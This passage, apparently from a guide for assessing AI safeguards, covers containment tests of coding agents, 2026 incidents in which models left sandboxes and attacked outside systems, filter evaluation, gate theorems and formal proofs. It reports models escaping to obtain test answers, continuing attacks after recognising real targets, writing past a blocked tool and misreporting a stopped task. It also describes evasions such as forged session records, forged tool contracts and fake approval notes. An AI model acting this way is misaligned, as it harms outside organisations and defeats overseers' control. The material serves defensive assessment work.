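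A failed attempt in the third step is easy to misread, because the tool may report an error after the data has left, or the test may never have made the attempt. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues judged results by inspecting the machine instead of trusting the tool's report, and counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it.

### Experiments on three coding agents

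Those experiments tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which read and write files and run commands on a developer's machine. Li and colleagues compared these agents with operating systems, which also control access to files, programs and networks. They listed 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in the agents. They judged most of the mechanisms from documentation, source code and earlier research, and tested 25 in 13 experiments.

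Each run started in a fresh container without internet access, and all three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the agent's tool calls. These runs tested whether the harness, the program that carries out those calls, blocks an action regardless of what the model does. In other runs, five for each setting, the real model chose what to do.

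Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the permitted folder, even in the agent's most permissive mode. This check was external to the model and worked whenever the agent used the tool, but it didn't cover another of the agent's tools that could also write files. In all five runs with the real model, the agent wrote the file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

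The other two agents had no such check in their file tools. In its stricter modes, Codex CLI relied on a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and Claude Code asked the user for approval. In the most permissive mode, all three agents could write outside the folder. A claim about any of them therefore has to state the mode, because a failure after the operator turns off the protections does not refute a claim about the default mode.

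The network tests show why an assessor should not rely on the model's choices. When the real model chose the actions, Codex CLI's agent reached a machine on the internal network in five out of five runs, Gemini CLI's in one and Claude Code's in none. The scripted runs showed that Claude Code's harness would have allowed the connection, but the model hadn't tried to make it. Five runs without a connection are also weak evidence about what the model will do later, because the true connection rate could be as high as 43 percent by the statistical method that Li and colleagues use.

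Other results bear on tamper resistance and on the list of components:

- In the most permissive mode, each agent could write to its own settings file. Li and colleagues did not test whether the agent then adopted the changed settings.
- Sub-agents could write outside the folder exactly when their parent could, in all 45 runs.
- Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task when the underlying process was still running. Codex CLI stopped its tasks correctly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping them.
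- When an agent resumed a saved session, it accepted a forged record as a message from the user. All three did this in eight runs out of eight, so saved sessions are another route by which an attacker's text can reach the model.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a model to review proposed actions. Li and colleagues replaced the reviewer's answer with garbled text, an empty reply, an error, a dropped connection or no reply at all. The action stayed blocked in all ten combinations of tool and failure, which is the result an assessor wants from the fourth step, although this took one to three minutes of retries. But both reviewers read text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI stores its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write. Li and colleagues did not try to trick the reviewers into approving harmful actions, so the experiment does not show how often that would work.

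Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 behaved as the analysis predicted. The tests refined the account of seven others and changed the verdict on two, so an assessor who read only the documentation would have had an incomplete or wrong picture of nine. The documentation left the behaviour of all 25 unclear, so the share would probably be lower among the mechanisms that were not tested.

### Two ways out in July 2026

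On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) names the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and its unreleased successor, which OpenAI had assigned to look for software vulnerabilities. According to Willison (2026), they were trying to get the solutions to the test they were taking.

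OpenAI had credited the sandbox with keeping the models off the internet. A barrier did exist, but the models got past it by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The sandbox wasn't strong enough to hold a model that could discover new flaws. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research group Palisade, thinks the models understood that OpenAI did not want them to leave. If he is right, both OpenAI and the models considered the environment closed, but the models looked for a way out anyway.

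The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. In the tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's machines. Irregular, an outside partner, supplied the test environment.

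In this case, the models had no barrier to get past. Anthropic's prompt told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew that the machines had a live internet connection. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

Anthropic had relied on a block that was not there, and nobody had checked for it. It acknowledges that testing every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the runs, could have caught the problem. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic had turned off the filters that its released models have. It believes those filters would have stopped the attacks.

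Both sandboxes were outside the model, so their location cannot explain either failure. The two sandboxes also need different tests. For Anthropic's partner, one attempt to connect to an outside machine would have exposed the error. For OpenAI, an ordinary connection attempt would probably have failed, making the sandbox look sound. Finding the flaw in OpenAI's sandbox took an attacker at least as capable as the models inside it.

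### Whether the model's behaviour is a carrying property

Anthropic's three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company's systems, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but by then it had already broken into a real company's application.

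In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) put more of the blame on the models. It still described a security failure, since the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. But it also faulted the models' conduct, saying that they may have explained away evidence that the internet was real and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

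Whether the model's conduct is a carrying property depends on the claim. It is not one for the claim that nothing in the sandbox can reach an outside machine. David and colleagues' proof shows how to argue for such a claim without assuming anything about the model's conduct, and an open connection stays open even if the model behaves well.

A broader claim would be that the tests harm nobody outside the company. That claim needs at least a working sandbox or a model that leaves real systems alone, and either could be enough. When the sandbox was missing, the safety of outside organisations depended on how the models behaved, although nobody had decided to rely on that.

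In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The test did not rely on a network block to protect people outside it, so any claim that they were safe had to rest on the model's conduct or on someone stopping it in time.

It is hard to establish that a model will behave well. Anthropic's newest model behaved best, but the company warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 tasks that could be won by cheating, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Conduct evidently depends on training, so an approver who relies on a model's good conduct needs fresh evidence for each new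 model.

Whether a sandbox contains a model depends partly on how capable the model is. A sandbox that contained last year's model may have a flaw that this year's model can find. The assessor should state in the containment claim how capable an attacker the sandbox has to withstand, and retest the sandbox when a stronger model arrives.

### How companies now test containment

Anthropic now asks outside testers of its unreleased models to check the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox should connect only to the model, and the model's access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Before the runs begin, testers should have the model look for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also make sure the exercise is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often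 look for another way to complete it.

Prompts should now tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of stating that it has no access. If the sandbox turns out to have internet access, the instruction still applies, but the statement would be false and may mislead the model about whether its targets are real. This change is easy to make, but it works only if the model obeys.

Anthropic also built a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model seems to be escaping or unexpectedly gains internet access. A search of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling. It did find various configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

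In August, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that OpenAI had also introduced stricter isolation, continuous monitoring and a two-week pause in some training. But on 20 September an agent in training got through a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

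Two of the four steps apply directly to this incident. Trying each route might have revealed the gap in the filter, and rehearsing the automatic stop might have shown that it did not work. The monitoring detected the escape, but detection limits the damage only if something then stops the agent.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes offline training environments and how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack them. It reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. Ordinary connection tests could easily miss problems like these.

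In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the resulting system, which combines sandboxing with model alignment, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report on that account, describes several barriers around the models. Sandboxes limit the files, tools and network resources a model can use, virtual machines separate the workloads, and the network and cloud infrastructure cut the training clusters off from the internet. OpenAI concedes that even this system cannot guarantee containment of a more capable model, so it keeps using its own models to attack the barriers.

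The company also changed how it stops a run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The infrastructure that runs the models enforces the stop, so it works even if a research project hasn't built its own. If Control Room fails, model output stops too, which is the behaviour the fourth step checks for. The 35 seconds start only after the decision to intervene, and in September the agent had already been online for 12 minutes when the alert went off.

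## Filters: checking what a deterministic rule decides

Rule-based filters are valued in large part because they are deterministic, which a language model acting as a judge often is not. Determinism is useful, but an assessor can't use it to determine whether the verdicts are right.

### What determinism gives

A model judge's verdict can change for reasons unrelated to the action it is judging. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, had language models judge 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, in batches of ten. When three of the models judged about 100 of the actions again, one at a time, 10 to 16 percent of their verdicts changed. For one judge, the service answered 50 of the 112 batches with a different model from the one requested, and in 36 of these the switch was visible only in the model name logged with each call. Another judge raised false alarms on 6 of 379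 harmless actions in one round and on 76 in a later one, although the records list the same model version for both.

A fixed rule set has none of these problems as long as nobody changes the rules or the code that prepares the text for them. If it blocks a dangerous command in a test, it will block the same command in use. Developers can keep every command that once got through as a regression test and check after each change that it is still blocked. With a random filter, one passed test is much weaker evidence, because a filter that blocks a command only half the time will still pass half its tests.

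A sentence such as "the administrator has approved this" has no effect on a pattern that looks for `rm -rf`, a command that deletes files, because the pattern doesn't interpret the sentence. People attribute this resistance to determinism, but a language model set up to give repeatable answers is also deterministic, and an attacker may still persuade it to approve the command. An attacker can also evade a literal pattern by writing `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing as `rm -rf`.

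### A fixed 5 percent against a random 5 percent

Suppose one filter always misses the same 5 percent of harmful requests, and another misses each harmful request with 5 percent probability, independently on each attempt. Sending each filter 1,000 different harmful requests once could not distinguish them, because each would miss about 50. Sending every request twice would, because the random filter would catch most of the requests it missed the first time.

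The two filters fail against different attackers. One attacker picks a single harmful request without knowledge of the filter and keeps resending it. The other has a copy of the fixed filter's rules and searches offline for a request that passes before sending anything. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt gets through.

| Attacker | Attempts | Fixed filter | Random filter |
|---|---|---|---|
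| Resends one request | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Resends one request | 50 | 5% | 92% |
| Has found a request that the fixed filter misses | 1 | 100% | 5% |
| Has found a request that the fixed filter misses | 50 | 100% | 92% |

The 92 percent is 1 − 0.95^50. The fixed filter is far better against the attacker who resends, but far worse than the random filter against a prepared attacker who has only one try. With fifty tries, the random filter's advantage against the prepared attacker almost disappears if a single success is enough. That advantage still matters if the harm grows with each success, because the prepared attacker gets all 50 requests past the fixed filter and on average 2.5 past the random one.

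Determinism does not protect against an attacker who rewords the request each time. If each new wording has an independent 5 percent chance of falling into the fixed filter's blind spot, an attacker who tries fifty wordings has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one past either filter. Locking the account after three refusals cuts that chance to 14 percent for both.

An operator can also combine the advantages of deterministic and randomized filters by computing the filter's random choices from the text and a secret key. The same text then always gets the same verdict, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it, and an attacker without the key cannot search for gaps offline. Rewording the text remains as effective as before.

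### One rule set and four miss rates

Yang also measured a real rule layer, the default rules of AgentTrust, a program that checks each action an agent proposes. The layer consists of 174 regular expressions, or text-matching patterns. The rules were deterministic on every set of actions, but their miss rate ranged from 6 to 77 percent across those sets.

| Set of actions | Harmful cases | Missed | Relation to the rules |
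|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust's own benchmark | 129 | 6.2% | The developers tuned the rules on it |
| Later cases from the same team | 344 | 6.1% | The team added rules when a case exposed a gap |
| Cloud, database and software-supply actions | 87 | 52.9% | The default rules do not target this area |
| Risky shell scripts from another team | 558 | 77% | Neither written nor tuned for these rules |

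Referrals to a human count as misses in the 77 percent figure but not in the others. The rules rarely refer anything, so this difference probably explains little of the gap.

The two low figures are weak evidence about new actions. AgentTrust's developers had used its own benchmark to write the rules. They also kept each of the later cases in the set after patching the gap it exposed, so 6.1 percent is the share still missed after the patches. But the patches changed the verdict on only one harmful case in that set. The subject matter probably explains more of the low figure than the patches do, since the same team wrote the rules and the cases.

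On the third set, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 63 percent, still many times the rate on the first two sets. No attacker was involved, and the actions came from an area the rules did not cover. Somebody who had read the rules could do much worse damage by writing actions that match none of them.

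Adding an extra pack of cloud rules reduced the misses on this set from 46 to 29. The pack's authors had not consulted these cases, so the improvement did not come from tuning on the test. A cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of the harmful actions in the first three sets combined. All three rule sets were deterministic and differed only in what they covered.

A claim such as "the filter misses at most 10 percent of the harmful actions our agent proposes" rests on the filter's coverage of those actions, and determinism only makes the tests repeatable. The assessor should ask for a miss rate on cases that resemble the agent's real work and that nobody used to write the rules. The rate should be reported separately for each kind of action, because pooling Yang's first three sets gives 13 percent, which doesn't describe any of the three. Once a developer has fixed a missed case, it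 belongs in the regression tests and can no longer be used to estimate the miss rate.

### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

For some rules a filter can do better than a low miss rate. *What Can Be Enforced?* gives a theorem about gates, which are filters that allow or block each action before it happens. Its example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money under three rules:

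- It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must never exceed a cap on any day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

All three rules are safety properties, a technical term for rules that say something bad never happens. If a sequence of actions breaks such a rule, it does so at some definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The actions up to that point are called a bad prefix. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has sent one recipient $300 and then $150. Both transfers are fine. A further $100 on the same day brings the total to $550, so the three transfers together form a bad prefix. Formally, if *P* is the set of acceptable infinite sequences,

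*P* is a safety property if every sequence outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. However long the confirmation has been missing, it may still come, so there is no bad prefix.

A gate is sound if it never lets a bad prefix happen, whatever the agent proposes, and transparent if it never blocks or changes anything in a sequence that follows the rule. By the theorem, a rule that at least one sequence can satisfy has a sound and transparent gate if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine from the actions so far whether the next one would complete a bad prefix.

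One direction of the proof gives the construction. The gate keeps track of the actions it has allowed and refuses exactly those that would complete a bad prefix. For the cap it needs one running total per recipient and day, and it allows a transfer of *v* only if

amount already sent + *v* ≤ cap.

For revocation it needs to remember a single fact, whether the user has revoked access.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some forbidden infinite sequence has no bad prefix, so after every step it could still continue in an acceptable way. A transparent gate must allow each step, so it allows the whole forbidden sequence. Under the confirmation rule, the gate cannot take back a payment once it is made, and blocking the payment would wrongly stop an agent that was about to confirm it. Requiring confirmation before payment makes the rule a safety property, which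 a gate can enforce.

The theorem is stated for deterministic gates, but determinism isn't what makes them work. As long as the agent has proposed only acceptable actions, soundness and transparency together allow only one verdict on the next action, so a gate that meets both conditions can't decide at random. A gate that only has to be sound may refuse at random, as the airline's check does.

The rule about personal data has the right form, and the gate can look up the recipient in the approved list. But no simple program can determine exactly whether an email contains personal data, because that depends on what the email means. The theorem assumes that the gate receives a correct answer to this question from outside. In practice, the answer comes from a fallible judge, so the gate is no more reliable than that judge.

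Checking the rules themselves also has a limit. If a rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every rule set whether it ever forbids anything. *What Can Be Enforced?* describes a more restricted language that still covers caps and revocation, and for which a program can determine this. A simple partial check in any language is to submit, for each rule, an action it should block.

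### How many requirements fit such rules

How practical exact rules are as a safeguard depends on how many real requirements they can express. The 74 percent that Hong and colleagues found is 93 of 126 requirements, and the share varies widely between the three benchmarks. Rules in code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for customer-service agents, 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that handles medical records. Language models wrote the medical requirements because that benchmark had none. Without the medical requirements, the share is 86 percent.

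The most common method is validating the tool call, which means comparing its arguments with the database before it runs. For example, the check might confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Validation alone was enough for 81, 65 and 47 percent of the enforceable requirements in the three benchmarks. The few requirements that needed a more elaborate method, such as tracking where data came from, were all in the medical benchmark.

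Rules could not enforce four kinds of requirement. Some concerned tone, such as staying neutral with a patient, and some told the agent not to make anything up. Others prescribed the order of a conversation or depended on common sense, such as "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could make the last one checkable by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". But that rule would refuse a customer who writes "I want my money back".

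Hong and colleagues also tested the checks on running agents. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents violated the enforceable ones in 20 to 78 percent of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. One explanation is that the agent learns what was wrong when a check blocks an action, so it can try something permitted.

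This is good evidence that an operator with a narrow agent should write such checks, but it does not show that they remove 74 percent of the risk, because the study counted requirements without weighing the harm from breaking them. For example, a bank could enforce nine minor rules in code and leave the tenth, about suspicious payments, to a model's judgement.

### What the impossibility results rule out

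Two papers from 2026 prove that a gatekeeper cannot be perfect if it must decide from the code whether a program written by an AI agent may run.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers the rule that a program must never open a certain safe. Suppose a program tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe only if it finds a solution. The program obeys the rule exactly when its search never succeeds. A gatekeeper that could certify every program that obeys the rule could therefore recognise every search that goes on forever, and Turing showed that no method can do this.

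For example, a program might look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote.

If a program breaks the rule against opening the safe, running it for long enough proves the violation, but no amount of running proves that a program will never open it. Pérez-Acle shows that for two other rules, keeping a secret out of the program's output and eventually answering every request, no method can confirm every violation, and no method can confirm every case of compliance.

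Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no guardrail can block all dangerous programs of a given kind and nothing else. Here, a kind consists of a dangerous program, known or unknown, and every program that behaves exactly like it. A finite list of banned programs cannot even block all of them, because anyone can write endless variants that behave the same, for instance by adding code that never runs. A list of approved tools also fails if it includes an interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives, because the agent can request the interpreter and pass it the dangerous program as data.

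These theorems rule out a gatekeeper that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but they don't rule out several weaker guarantees. The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper suggests more than its theorems prove.

- A cautious gatekeeper can still refuse every dangerous program, as David and colleagues noted about vetting tools. Pérez-Acle proves that it can also admit every program it is obliged to admit, whenever a checkable list contains all of those and nothing it must refuse. Linux does something similar with small programs that users load into the core of the system, admitting only those it can prove safe.
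- A gate can block the harmful action when the program attempts it. It then has no need to predict what the program will do, which is why the theorems do not affect the spending cap.
- With a time limit, the question becomes answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox for the whole period. No checker that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. A program could ask the checker for a verdict on itself and then do the opposite, so any verdict that arrives early enough is wrong.

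Franco and Gershenson obtain a similar result for agents with limited memory and running time. One can decide in principle whether such an agent is safe, given a method for recognising a dangerous program. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A gatekeeper cannot avoid this limit by using randomness. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomized classifier were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, it could be converted into a deterministic classifier that was always right, which is impossible.

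The theorems also do not establish how often a gatekeeper will err on ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Running each for 8 steps missed up to 30 percent of the unsafe ones, depending on the program's length, but running them for 128 steps missed none. However, each of the seven gatekeepers that did less work than running the whole program misjudged the program written to defeat it, at every time limit tested. An assessor should therefore worry about the theorems when an attacker can choose the code, and much less when an honest agent writes short scripts.

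Before accepting the theorems as an objection to a safeguard, the assessor can ask three questions. Does the agent submit programs in a general-purpose language with no time limit? Does the rule concern what a program does, or only how its text looks? Must the gatekeeper base every verdict on evidence a machine can check? For the airline agent, the objection fails at the first question because the agent only calls a few fixed tools.

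### False inputs to a correct gate

The gate that enforces the daily spending cap needs the correct date. If an attacker can set the date on each transfer, they can assign every transfer to a different day so that the running total never reaches the cap. This is the same problem as a wrong entry in the airline's database, so *What Can Be Enforced?* includes a trusted clock in the trusted base.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, study the same weakness in a gate that hides dangerous tools from an agent. For each tool, the gate reads a contract that describes what the tool needs and produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The gate looks for the most efficient series of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the agent only the next tool in it. If that tool is risky, the user must also have authorised it. The agent cannot call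 hidden tools, even if it obeys a malicious instruction.

Suppose the task is to summarise an email. Sending an email does not help, so the gate hides the sending tool. An attacker who relabels that tool as low-risk gains nothing, because the tool is still useless for the task. But the attacker can get the tool shown without persuading the agent or altering the gate. If they forge the contract to state that the sending tool produces the summary in one step, the tool appears to be the shortest way to reach the goal, so the gate shows it to the agent.

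Iyer and Babu show that no setting of the gate's risk penalty, however high, stops this attack, because the forged contract also gives the tool a low risk rating. The claim depends on whether the contracts are true, above all about what each tool needs and produces.

Their defence, ContractGuard, adds three checks between the contracts and the gate:

1. It accepts a contract only from a trusted signer, and otherwise uses a trusted copy. This stops an outsider's forgery.
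2. It compares the important fields with the trusted copy, even if the signature is good, and restores any that differ. This stops a trusted supplier from claiming too much for a tool.
3. While a tool runs, it discards any effect that the contract did not declare. This catches a tool whose contract is honest but whose behaviour is not.

An early version of the first check looked only at who had signed. Iyer and Babu tried every attack in their model and found that an attacker could keep a trusted signature and delete the authorisation requirement. The second check now covers this, and with all three checks, none of the modelled attacks succeeded. The forged contract worked against the unprotected gate with each of six current language models, and ContractGuard stopped it every time.

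ContractGuard depends on nobody being able to forge a trusted signature or alter the trusted copy. It also does not protect against a trusted copy that was wrong from the start. For example, if the developer forgot to record that a tool also emails a receipt, the third check may discard that effect from the gate's records, but the email will already have been sent. An approver should therefore list every input the gate relies on and ask who can change it and who has checked that it is accurate.

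### Certificates for a fallible judge

Rules about meaning, like the one on personal data, still need a judge, and that judge makes mistakes. Researchers have tried to give such judges a guarantee. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) introduced an early example, called erase-and-check. By then, attackers had found strings of apparent gibberish that, when added to the end of a harmful request, made a model answer it.

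Erase-and-check gives a classifier the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token (a word or part of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. It blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of these versions. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. So if the classifier flags the original, erase-and-check blocks the altered prompt too.

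That step is a proof, but it only extends the classifier's accuracy on unaltered requests to altered ones. With Llama 2 as the classifier, the certified detection rate was just over 90 percent, because Llama 2 caught that share of unaltered harmful prompts in a test. The certified rate was thus measured on one set of prompts and doesn't cover kinds of harmful request missing from that set. The extra versions also give the classifier more chances to flag a harmless prompt.

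The argument also holds when the classifier is not deterministic. If the classifier has a 90 percent probability of catching the original request, erase-and-check has at least that probability of catching the altered one.

A later version of the paper used a small classifier trained for the task, and the certified rate rose with the classifier's accuracy. But the certificate covers only added tokens, so it does not apply when an attacker rewrites the request. As Yang notes, attacks that adapt to the defence have defeated published protections against both harmful requests and instructions hidden in text.

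The certificate in *What Can Be Enforced?* does not depend on a particular form of attack. It uses conformal risk control, a statistical method for choosing how suspicious a judge must be before the gate blocks. The operator collects *n* harmful examples, has the judge score them, and picks a threshold at which *k* of them get through, such that

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the target miss rate.

The expected miss rate on new harmful actions is then no higher than the target, regardless of how good the judge is. A bad judge requires a threshold that blocks more harmless actions.

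The guarantee assumes that the harmful examples and the harmful actions in use are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change any probabilities. This holds if both come at random from the same source. It fails if the agent moves to a new kind of work, as with AgentTrust's rules and the cloud actions, or if an attacker picks actions that the judge is likely to miss. The guarantee is also an average over all harmful actions, so the judge could still miss every action of one rare kind.

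*What Can Be Enforced?* applied the method to 23 judges with a target of 5 percent, and every judge met it only by blocking everything. The number of examples is enough to explain this. The experiment used half of its 35 harmful instructions to choose the threshold. With 18 examples and no misses, the formula gives 1/19, or 5.3 percent, which is above the target, so even a perfect judge would have had to block everything. A judge needs at least 19 examples to meet the target without doing so. With a target of 10 percent, one judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of harmful instructions but blocked 78 percent of harmless ones, so a certificate should come with its false-alarm rate.

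Long tasks need more examples if the operator divides the risk target among the steps. To keep the risk for a ten-step task below 5 percent, for example, the operator can limit each step to 0.5 percent, which takes at least 199 harmful examples. If enough recorded tasks exist, the operator can avoid dividing the target by choosing the threshold using whole tasks.

The paper also tested the effect of text written to influence the judge, by adding a 16-token note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. If an attacker can raise the miss rate on each step by at most *η*, the risk over *H* steps can exceed the target by as much as *H* × *η*. An operator who knew that *η* was small could compensate with a stricter threshold. But experiments show only how well the attacks tried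 so far have worked, so they cannot establish an upper limit on *η*.

Erase-and-check would in principle cover this note, because it is shorter than 20 tokens and comes at the end, so one of the versions checked would be the text without it. The two certificates thus depend on different assumptions about the attacker, and an approver has to compare those assumptions with the attacks they expect in use.

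A filter's score on a fixed list can also mislead because blocking an action changes what the agent tries next. *What Can Be Enforced?* ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. With a gate built on a small model, 34 attacks that had succeeded without the gate failed, but 5 succeeded only when it was present. With a gate built on a larger model that blocked less, 29 attacks failed that had succeeded without it and 22 succeeded only when it was present, so the gate had little clear effect overall. A list of labelled actions can't show these changes, so the operator has to rerun the agent with the filter in place.

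## Verified software: checking what the proof covers

If a program and its specification both have formal semantics, people can prove that the program meets the specification on every input. Testing cannot establish this, because a program such as a compressor that accepts files of up to a gigabyte has far more possible inputs than anyone could try. "Formally verified" is therefore one of the strongest labels a safeguard can have, but it always refers to a particular theorem, which may not cover the harm the approver is worried about.

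A correctness theorem usually has this form:

if the hypotheses *H* hold, then the program, as modelled by *M*, satisfies the specification *S*.

The proof shows that the specification *S* follows from the assumptions *H* and the model *M*. It does not show that *H* holds in use, that *M* matches the program that runs, or that *S* describes what people need.

Formal semantics is a supporting property by the removal test. A decompressor that returns the right data for every file is correct whether or not anyone has proved it. But without formal semantics, nobody could show that it is correct for every file, so there may be no other practical way to assure a claim that allows no failures.

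### Five steps for reading a proof

1. Find the theorem. A phrase such as "verified end to end" isn't one. If the project has many theorems about separate parts, ask whether anyone has proved that the parts work together.
2. List its hypotheses, including any axioms, which the proof checker accepts without proof. The theorem doesn't apply when a hypothesis is false. If the hypotheses contradict each other, it never applies, so ask for one concrete case that satisfies them all. Search too for commands such as `sorry` in the proof language Lean, which let a file compile with a gap in the proof.
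3. Mark which code the theorem covers. The code that reads input files or connects the verified part to other software often has no theorem.
4. Name the trusted base. It usually includes the compiler, the runtime (support code that every compiled program uses), any tool that translates the code into the model, and the proof checker, whose own faults are a separate subject.
5. Compare the specification with the harm to be prevented. No proof checker can do this, because the harm appears in the safety claim and not in the code.

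### lean-zip

In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a test of lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files. Ten AI agents had written the program and proved it correct in Lean.

One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any level, and then decompressing the result returns the original data. The size limit is its only hypothesis. The theorem doesn't cover files that this compressor didn't produce, such as an archive built by an attacker. It also doesn't establish that the compressed file is smaller, since two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. Other theorems in the project cover parts of the compression format.

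The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation from the code, so that Claude, an AI agent, would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The blogger then gave Claude the code and a set of fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified application code, but found two faults elsewhere.

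One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive's header gives the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the figure to the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, which is written in C++. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes. But this sum wraps around to zero at 2^64, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program could then write far past the end of the reserved space, an error that attackers can sometimes use to take control of a machine. The fault affected every version of Lean released up to then.

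Neither fault contradicts a theorem, because the archive reader was outside the code the proof covered and the runtime was part of the trusted base. An operator who unpacked files from strangers was still exposed to both faults. An operating-system memory limit would have contained the first one without any proof.

The clean result is also weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. Fuzzers mainly detect crashes and memory errors, which the round-trip theorem doesn't cover, and the unverified archive reader had no memory errors of its own either. Lean's type system, which prevents many such errors in any program, probably explains much of the result. Claude gave the same explanation without knowing that the code was verified.

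An older test had a similar result. In 2011, researchers used Csmith, which generates random C programs, to test CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its optimisation steps preserve a program's meaning. They found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisations, according to kirancodes.me.

### SP1 Hypercube: 51 of 62 instructions

A project may also have finished fewer proofs than it announces. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, so others can accept the result without rerunning the program. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified the system's "entire core" in Lean. The announcement listed 62 machine instructions, checked against the official specification of RISC-V, an open design for processors.

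In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) examined the published proofs and found complete and correct ones for 51 instructions. The other 11 had various gaps.

| Instructions | Gap |
|---|---|
| SLTI (compare with a constant) | The hypotheses contradict each other |
| JALR (jump to a computed address) | A hypothesis excludes some valid inputs |
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | No theorem |
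| LB, LBU (load one byte) | Unfinished proof |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU (load two or four bytes) | Unfinished proof, and the specification describes loading one byte |

A copying error made the SLTI theorem require the same table entry to be both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof. The instruction itself was correct, and it was easy to prove correct once someone had fixed the typo. An empty theorem like this one can be proved whether or not the code has a bug.

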